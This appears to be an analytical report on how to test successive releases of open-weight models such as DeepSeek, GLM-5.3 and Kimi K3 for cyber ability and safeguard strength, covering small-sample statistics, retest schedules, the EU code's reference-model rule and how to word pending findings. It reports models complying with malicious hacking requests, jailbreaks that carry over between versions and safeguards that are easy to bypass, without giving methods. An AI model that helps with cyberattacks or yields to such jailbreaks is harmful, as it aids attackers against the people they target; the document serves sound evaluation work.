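GLM-5.3 improved a great deal at command-line work and exploits but little on Agents' Last Exam. An overall rating would average these differences away.

An improvement in cyber ability alone would barely show in a model's overall rating. CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro gave equal weight to five domains, including cyber. If a successor gained 230 points in cyber and nothing in the other four, its overall rating would rise by only about 46 points. NIST gives V4 Pro's rating a margin of 28 points either way, and the difference between two such ratings has a margin of about 40, so a reader of the overall chart could easily mistake a large increase in hacking ability for noise.

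CAISI deals with this by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks, but that scale still combines different skills, and the result depends on which tasks are included. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's cyber index and puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, whereas CAISI estimated a gap of about four months. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledges that GLM-5.3 is better at finding and verifying flaws than at deeper exploitation or complete operations. Testers should therefore publish the score on each kind of task alongside any rating.

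### How much a small test can show

CAISI's private set of malicious cyber requests has 30 items. If a model answered none of them, an evaluator could conclude, at the usual 95% confidence, only that it answers less than about 10% of such requests. A model that answers 10% of them would still refuse all 30 about 4% of the time.

If a result never occurs in n attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. A tester therefore needs about 300 refusals in a row to bring the limit on the compliance rate down to 1%. The same rule applies when a model fails every task. Kimi K3 ran code of the attacker's choice in none of 41 ExploitBench tasks, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 7%.

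Comparing two versions takes more data, because chance affects both results. If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of requests that each version needs is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 5% to 10% takes roughly 430 requests per version. With 30 requests per version, the tester has the same chance only if the rate rises from 5% to about 31%.

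Asking each of the 30 requests 15 times gives 450 answers, but they aren't independent, because a model tends to treat the same request the same way each time. With a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, the 450 answers would give about as much information as one answer to each of 56 different requests. Repeats help measure how a model handles those 30 requests, but not how it handles others.

K2-Horizon's 16,458 answers are enough to detect very small changes in an overall rate. But they are spread over 88 tasks, or about 187 answers per task. That is enough to reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 13% on an average task, but not a rise from 5% to 8%.

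A suite of that size also produces false alarms. If a tester checked all 88 tasks separately at the 5% level, about four would appear to have changed even if nothing had. The tester should name the few most important comparisons in advance and retest any surprising result on new items before reporting it.

### Comparing the same items

A fixed core lets the tester compare two versions item by item, which removes much of the noise from differences between items. Suppose both versions face the same 100 harmful requests and give the same result on 89. The new version answers nine that the old one refused and refuses two that the old one answered.

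Only the 11 items whose results changed help show whether the new version is better or worse. If it were neither, each of those items would be equally likely to change in either direction, like a coin toss. Eleven tosses split nine to two or more unevenly, in either direction, about 6.5% of the time, so p is about 0.065, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. One more new failure would lower p to about 0.04.

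Comparing results item by item is more likely to detect a change between versions than comparing totals. If the old version answered 10 requests and the new one answered 17, a test using only those totals would give a p-value of about 0.15. Readers can't make the item-by-item comparison themselves if a tester publishes only totals.

Some items change only because a model's answers vary from run to run. Running the old version twice shows how many. If six items differ between those two runs, the 11 changes between versions are less remarkable, though a split of nine in one direction and two in the other would still be a reason to look closer.

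A small test set can establish little on its own. In Irregular's scenario test, GLM-5.2 completed none of the long attacks, and GLM-5.3 later completed three of 13. If both models faced the same 13 and were equally capable, three changes would all go in the same direction one time in four. These results alone wouldn't establish that GLM-5.3 improved, but it probably did, since other testers also found it much stronger.

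Testers can detect smaller changes between versions if they record partial progress. GLM-5.2 often finished the reconnaissance or an early stage of the attack before it stalled. If a later version reached the fourth stage instead of the second, a score for each stage could show the improvement, but the count of completed attacks would still be zero.

### Showing that two versions are about the same

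A p-value of 0.065 doesn't show that the new version is as safe as the old one, because the results on the 100 items are compatible with anything from no change to about 14 more harmful answers per 100. Small tests nearly always fail to find a change, so a tester who treated that failure as proof of safety would be most reassured by the weakest tests.

To show that two versions are equivalent, the tester first chooses the largest difference that wouldn't matter, called the margin. The tester then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two versions' rates, and can claim equivalence if the whole interval lies within the margin. If the true difference is as large as the margin, this method wrongly finds equivalence at most 5% of the time.

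If each version answers five of 100 harmful requests, the confidence interval for the difference between their rates runs from about 5.1 percentage points lower to 5.1 points higher. Although the two results are identical, this interval is slightly too wide to show that the rates are equivalent within five points. If each version answers 20 of 400, the interval shrinks to about 2.5 points either way, which is narrow enough to show equivalence.

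A stricter margin requires many more requests. If both versions really answer 5% of requests, a tester needs about 330 requests per version for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points, and about 2,000 per version for two points. A tester who only needs to rule out a deterioration can use a one-sided test, which requires about 235 requests per version for the five-point margin.

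For example, The Straits Times reports Anthropic's success rates for complete exploits as 12% for GLM-5.3 and 14% for Mythos Preview. With 410 attempts each, the 90% interval for the difference runs from 5.3 points lower for GLM-5.3 to 2.4 points higher. The two models are therefore equivalent on this test within six points but not within five. The attempts probably included repeated tries at the same flaws, which would make the interval wider.

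The tester has to set the margin before seeing the results, and it should depend on how much harm a failure would do. Even a two-point difference in a jailbreak's success rate can matter, because attackers can try again. A jailbreak that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 20 independent tries about 18% of the time. At 3%, it succeeds at least once about 46% of the time.

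## When to test again, and what can be said before the results

R1 had been out for 253 days when the US government published findings on it, and DeepSeek had released five newer versions by then. For Kimi K3, the gap was only seven days. Anyone who relies on such findings has to decide which new releases need testing soon and what to tell people about those not yet tested.

### How long published findings took

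The table counts the days from each model's release to the first findings that the US government published on it.

| Model | Released | Findings published | Days | Newer version already out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 40 | Yes |
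| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro preview | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 | No |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 | No |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 | 34 | No |

Since December 2025, each CAISI report has come out while the model it covered was still the newest in its line, but a newer model can follow within weeks. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 only 28 days after NIST published the findings on GLM-5.2. The findings on the V4 Pro preview stayed current for 104 days, and those on Kimi K3 for 92.

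In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official who led the department's AI diplomacy recalls seeing CAISI test R1 within a week of its release. The official says the results then stayed inside the government for months because Commerce Department leaders were indecisive. This is the recollection of one person, who wants the government to test more Chinese models, but it fits the dates, since CAISI later tested V3.1 and published the results within 40 days.

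If the account is right, more staff and computers would have done little to speed up the R1 findings. A publication deadline of, for example, two weeks after testing ends, with a public explanation for any extension, would have helped more. Speeding up slow testing takes money, hardware and a test suite that is ready to run. The official asks for a clear directive from the commerce secretary and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing.

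GLM-5.2 is the only model for which published dates separate the time taken to complete the assessment from the time taken to publish it. According to NIST, CAISI completed the assessment 22 days after the model's release, and publication followed nine days later.

The two seven-day reports were quick partly because they covered less. For V4 Pro, NIST published results on capability and cost but none on jailbreaks or hijacking. UK AISI and CAISI called their Kimi K3 report preliminary and limited it to cyber ability and related safeguards. The slower GLM-5.2 report also covered hijacking, jailbreaks and biology.

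UK AISI has taken longer to publish results. It internally tested open-weight models released from January to September 2025, but published its first analysis of how far such models trail closed ones in July 2026, at least nine months after the last of those releases.

### What should prompt a new test

Most teams would fall behind if they fully tested every release. DeepSeek released five models in the 78 days from 31 July to 17 October 2026. A team that spent 22 days on each, as CAISI did on GLM-5.2, would have needed 110 days for DeepSeek alone.

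Testing on fixed dates costs less but misses many releases. A tester who ran DeepSeek's newest release on the first day of each quarter from January 2025 to October 2026 would have covered seven of the 14 releases in DeepSeek's log, testing V3.2 twice and skipping R1. Fixed dates are more useful for hosted services, where regular tests can detect unannounced changes.

A new base model is a good reason for a full test, but testers who ran full tests only then would have missed two of the largest changes in cyber ability. R1-0528 doubled R1's score on hacking puzzles, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on exploit development, though each shared its predecessor's base model.

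A quick screen, in which the tester runs a few tasks on both versions, would probably have detected the change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. In the Japanese institute's test, GLM-5.2 reached at least the third of five stages in five of 41 tasks, and GLM-5.3 did so in 31. On ten of those tasks picked at random, the tester could expect GLM-5.2 to reach that stage in about one and GLM-5.3 in seven or eight. If a gain of at least four tasks triggered a full test, the screen would have triggered one more than nine times in ten.

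Ten tasks are too few to detect smaller changes reliably. A ten-task screen would have missed R1-0528's rise from 17% to 36% on the Cybench hacking puzzles about four times in five. A screen also misses changes that its tasks don't test, so a short coding test couldn't have shown that V3.2-Speciale refused requests much less often than V3.2.

Some tests become more urgent as a model is more widely used. An agent that is easy to hijack does more harm when more companies use it, and so does a chatbot that repeats official propaganda. NIST reported that a month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had at the same age, which would have been a fair reason to put off some of those tests. But popularity is a poor basis for deciding when to test for cyberattack risks, because one skilled attacker with a copy can do serious damage.

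It also makes sense to test a model before buying it, while the buyer can still choose a different one. NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to support the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, with evaluations during procurement.

### A schedule that combines the triggers

The schedule below gives every release a short check and saves longer tests for releases that need them. Its deadlines are suggestions, set with CAISI's seven-day and 22-day assessments in mind.

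| Step | When to do it | What the tester does | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Every release | Compares files and release notes, and marks old findings "not tested on this version" | Same day |
| Screen | Once the tester has access | Runs short tests of ability, refusals, known jailbreaks and hijacking on both versions | 3 days |
| Partial retest | A jump in the screen or the developer's own scores, or new post-training when people rely on a safeguard finding | Reruns the full tests in the affected fields and searches for new attacks | 3 weeks |
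| Full retest | A new base model, wide adoption or a planned purchase | Runs the whole suite | 6 weeks |
| Routine check | Every three months | Repeats the screen on hosted services | 3 days |

The record for GLM-5.3 would have been informative on launch day, when Z.ai announced that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2, new post-training and large gains in finding and exploiting software flaws. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported all of this three days later. A tester who retested only when the base model changed would have kept using GLM-5.2's cyber results.

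Under the schedule, Z.ai's own scores would have directly triggered a partial retest of cyber ability. The new post-training would have added refusals and hijacking to the retest, because companies that run the model as an agent depend on those findings. The three weeks would have run from the release of the weights in late August to mid-September.

CAISI met that deadline for cyber ability or missed it by no more than two days. Fasano and colleagues date its report to 17 September, 20 to 23 days after the weights became available. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute published its GLM-5.3 results on 30 October, 77 days after the launch. No one has published a repeat of CAISI's hijacking tests on GLM-5.3, so the schedule would have made the most difference for hijacking.

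### Z.ai's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before it planned to release the weights. Axios reported that the company wanted to use the time to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls, and that only selected security partners had access. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public.

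The delay may have been shorter than planned. An article on the Italian website Noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, dates the release of the weights to 25 August, 11 days after launch. One website is weak evidence for an exact date, so the release is best recorded as "25–28 August" until someone checks the upload history.

Even 11 days would have been enough for a useful early test. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 findings in seven days, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. At the same pace, findings on GLM-5.3 could have appeared on 21 August, giving companies time to prepare before anyone could download the model and Z.ai time to reconsider. But government testers would have needed access from the first day, and there is no public sign that they had it.

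Results from such a period may not apply to the model the public gets. If Z.ai strengthened its controls during the delay, its partners may have tested a version with weaker safeguards than the released one. A developer could prevent this confusion by fixing the weights before the last round of testing and publishing their hash. It would also need to publish the results. The model page for *GLM-5.3* reports cyber scores but no tests of safeguards, so outsiders can't tell what the two-week delay achieved. A month later, Fasano and colleagues still found the safeguards easy to bypass.

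The smaller GLM-5.3 Flash also reached users early, but under another name. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it became popular on OpenRouter and other platforms as "Ox Alpha" before Z.ai confirmed what it was. Anyone could test Ox Alpha, but testers did not know which company's earlier models to compare it with. Their findings could be applied to GLM-5.3 Flash only after Z.ai's announcement, and only if the released weights were the same as those tested.

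### The EU's rule for a "similarly safe or safer" model

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, includes a rule about when an earlier safety assessment can replace part of a new one. Companies can voluntarily follow the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models.

Under the code, a company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. For example, it can skip the otherwise required independent outside evaluation. The company must judge this separately for each serious risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. The first three conditions in the table concern the reference model, and the last three concern the new one.

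| Condition, in summary | Can an outside tester check it? |
|---|---|
| The reference model was on the market before the code came out, or it went through the code's full risk process and its risk was acceptable | The release date, yes; the risk process, only with the developer's help |
| The company knows enough about the reference model's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards | Partly, from the weights and tests |
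| There is no other good reason to think the reference model's risk is unacceptable | Partly, from published findings |
| The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm | Partly, by expert judgement |
| The new model scores no higher on relevant short benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no real risk | Yes |
| No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards would be expected to raise the risk | Only for differences that outsiders can see |

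GLM-5.3 fails the benchmark condition for cyber risk because it scored far higher than GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 would also be a doubtful reference model. It came out after the code, so it would need the full risk process, and CAISI had found that its safeguards allowed help with exploits.

V3.2-Exp is a closer case. DeepSeek's benchmarks showed almost no gain over V3.1-Terminus, so it might have met the benchmark condition. But DeepSeek had changed the attention mechanism and repeated the post-training, and had published nothing about refusals. To find out whether the risk had risen, an outsider would have had to test refusals and hijacking, which is most of the work that the rule is meant to save.

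The condition about known differences is demanding for a developer, which has the training records, but far too easy for an outsider to meet, because someone who knows little about a model knows of few differences. The code partly guards against this by requiring good knowledge of the reference model and a wider safety margin when the company is uncertain.

Outside testers still have a reason to test again if a new release fails any of the rule's conditions that they can check. Passing those conditions isn't enough to skip the test, because the release might fail the ones they can't check.

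### Whether a judgement about the developer can outlast a version

Old findings are at least a reason to be careful with a new model on the day it appears, when a buyer has no other information about it. GLM-5.3's cyber results and the difference in refusals between V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale support treating a finding as lapsed as soon as the developer releases a new version, but doing so without exception would have meant ignoring the V3.2 jailbreak that later worked on V4 Pro every time.

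Many American officials base their arguments on the developer or the country instead. In a November 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE equipment and DJI drones. They argue that Washington acted on those products only after they had spread through American networks and businesses. A government that waits for test results on each new model could repeat that mistake.

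US law has precedents for judging a supplier without testing each product. Just Security describes the Commerce Department's June 2024 ban on Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The department reasoned that Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services and that the company's software had deep access to customers' computers. The ban did not depend on how well the software worked. A January 2025 rule on connected vehicles covered a whole category of technology from companies under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

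This reasoning is strong for DeepSeek's app or API. Users send their text to a company under Chinese law, and a new version changes neither the law nor the company's duty to obey it. The reasoning is weaker for weights downloaded to an American server, because they make no outside connections, whereas Kaspersky's software contacted the company for updates. Just Security accepts that no data flows to China from a model run this way, but argues that the model can still repeat propaganda or be easy to hijack. Those are claims about behaviour, so they need evidence from the version in use.

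The joint advisory of 8 September 2026 is also about companies. In it, the NSA, with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), accuses China-based AI companies of industrial-scale distillation campaigns against U.S. AI companies. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. According to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

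Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the agencies date the campaigns back to 2024 and believe the Chinese government was probably aware of them. If the allegations are true, they will still be true after the companies release new models. They are a reason to expect capabilities to improve quickly, and perhaps to avoid doing business with the companies, but they don't show whether GLM-5.3 refuses to help with a cyberattack.

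Using a judgement about a country to fill a gap in the test results causes problems. Just Security states that CAISI has found Chinese models growing closer to the party line with every new release, in Mandarin, English and other languages. But in its 2025 results, CAISI ranked R1-0528 as more censored than the newer V3.1, which doesn't fit that claim.

The same article calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak", citing "one DeepSeek model" that complied with every request for help with hacking and scams. The article doesn't identify the version. When it came out, CAISI had already reported that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, which readers could have compared with the DeepSeek example.

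Judgements about a developer can also become outdated. The House committees report that Chinese developers' commercial terms are shifting, and that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. According to Just Security, Kimi K3's licence requires such an agreement with Moonshot if a company sells access to models and has more than $20 million in annual revenue. A judgement about a company should therefore carry a date too, and be reviewed when the company's ownership, legal position or licensing changes.

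### Products that still run an older version

When DeepSeek replaces a model, other companies may keep using the old one. Rakuten AI 3.0, the Japanese model based on DeepSeek V3, came out more than a year after V3 and three months after V3.2. Someone assessing it should start with findings about V3, because results for V3.2 or V4 describe models that Rakuten didn't use.

CAISI hasn't published findings on V3 itself, so the closest evidence is SpeechMap's test, in which V3 was far less evasive in Chinese than R1-0528. Applying R1-0528's result to Rakuten's model would therefore greatly exaggerate the likely censorship. Rakuten may also have changed V3's behaviour with its own training, so even the V3 result is only a starting point.

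Homeland Security Newswire reports that the Japanese lab Abeja and the makers of Sea-Lion, Singapore's flagship model, both built on Alibaba's Qwen. "Built on Qwen" could mean any of dozens of releases, so a buyer should ask for the exact version. The House committees also discuss models that companies adapt, rename and pass into other products without disclosing where they came from.

Companies that host a model don't necessarily test its new releases. Just Security notes that Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, R1. Microsoft states in its current documentation that models it doesn't sell directly have "not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the assessment to customers. Customers can't apply the claim about R1 to a newer DeepSeek model from the same catalogue.

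Attackers can also keep using old versions. The House committees cite public reports that whoever breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used a Chinese-made hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A later DeepSeek release with better refusals would not change the copy inside such a tool.

A finding about fixed weights stays valid for those weights, so an archive shouldn't delete it when a successor appears. But it is then no longer accurate to say that the finding describes "DeepSeek" or "the current model".

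### What to say while a test is pending

On the day GLM-5.3 launched, a reader of CAISI's GLM-5.2 report could still have made useful statements about the new model. These statements needed different levels of confidence, and each needed a condition for withdrawing it.

| Finding about GLM-5.2 | Wording for GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 | Replace the wording when |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6 | "Probably higher. Z.ai reports large gains, which nobody outside the company has confirmed." | An independent cyber test appears, as CAISI's did on 17 September |
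| Refused most openly malicious cyber requests | "Not yet tested. Z.ai has repeated the post-training." | A test of refusals appears, as Anthropic's did on 29 September |
| No public hijacking attack succeeded | "Not yet tested. Don't rely on the GLM-5.2 result." | Someone publishes a hijacking test |
| Users who run the model can get round its safeguards | "Will also apply to GLM-5.3 once its weights are public." | No new test is needed while the weights remain available |

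"Not yet tested" is better than "no evidence of a problem", which readers can take to mean that someone looked for one. Giving a reason for every "probably" lets readers drop the inference if the reason turns out to be wrong. In the cyber row, the reason is Z.ai's own scores.

A pending statement should also have an expiry date, because the new test may never happen. Three months is a reasonable limit for the model lines discussed here, given how often their developers release new models. On that date the writer has to check the evidence again and either renew the statement or withdraw it.

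Corrections need the same care. NIST updated its Kimi K3 page on 12 August 2026, 20 days after publishing it, but the page doesn't list what changed. To find out, someone who had quoted the July text would have to compare a saved copy with the current page. A one-line note giving the old wording, the new wording and the reason for the change would be enough. If only the inference about a successor was wrong, the note should say that the measurement on the older version still stands.

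We can apply these rules to a sentence people might well have repeated when DeepSeek released V3.2 on 1 December 2025: "DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of malicious requests."

That sentence leaves out most of what a reader needs. NIST named the model as R1-0528 and specified that CAISI had used a common jailbreaking technique. "Most secure" compared it with only two other DeepSeek versions, R1 and V3.1. By December DeepSeek had released V3.1-Terminus, V3.2-Exp, V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale, and any of them might have been more secure. A better version for that day would be:

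In results published on 30 September 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek R1-0528, released in May, responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models tested. CAISI ran R1-0528's weights itself, without the filters in DeepSeek's app. DeepSeek released V3.2 today, 1 December 2025. CAISI has not published a test of it, and the 94% figure does not apply to it. We infer that V3.2 is probably also easier to jailbreak than those US models, because CAISI found this weakness in DeepSeek's earlier models. This inference stands only until someone publishes a jailbreak test of V3.2 or until 1 March 2026, whichever comes first. The R1-0528 result remains valid for anyone using those weights.

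Once *ForesightSafety Bench* had measured V3.2's resistance to jailbreaks, the expiry condition would have required the writer to replace the inference with that result and name the benchmark. The writer would have needed to add another note when the V3.2 jailbreak that later worked on V4 Pro was discovered. The paragraph about R1-0528 would have needed no change.
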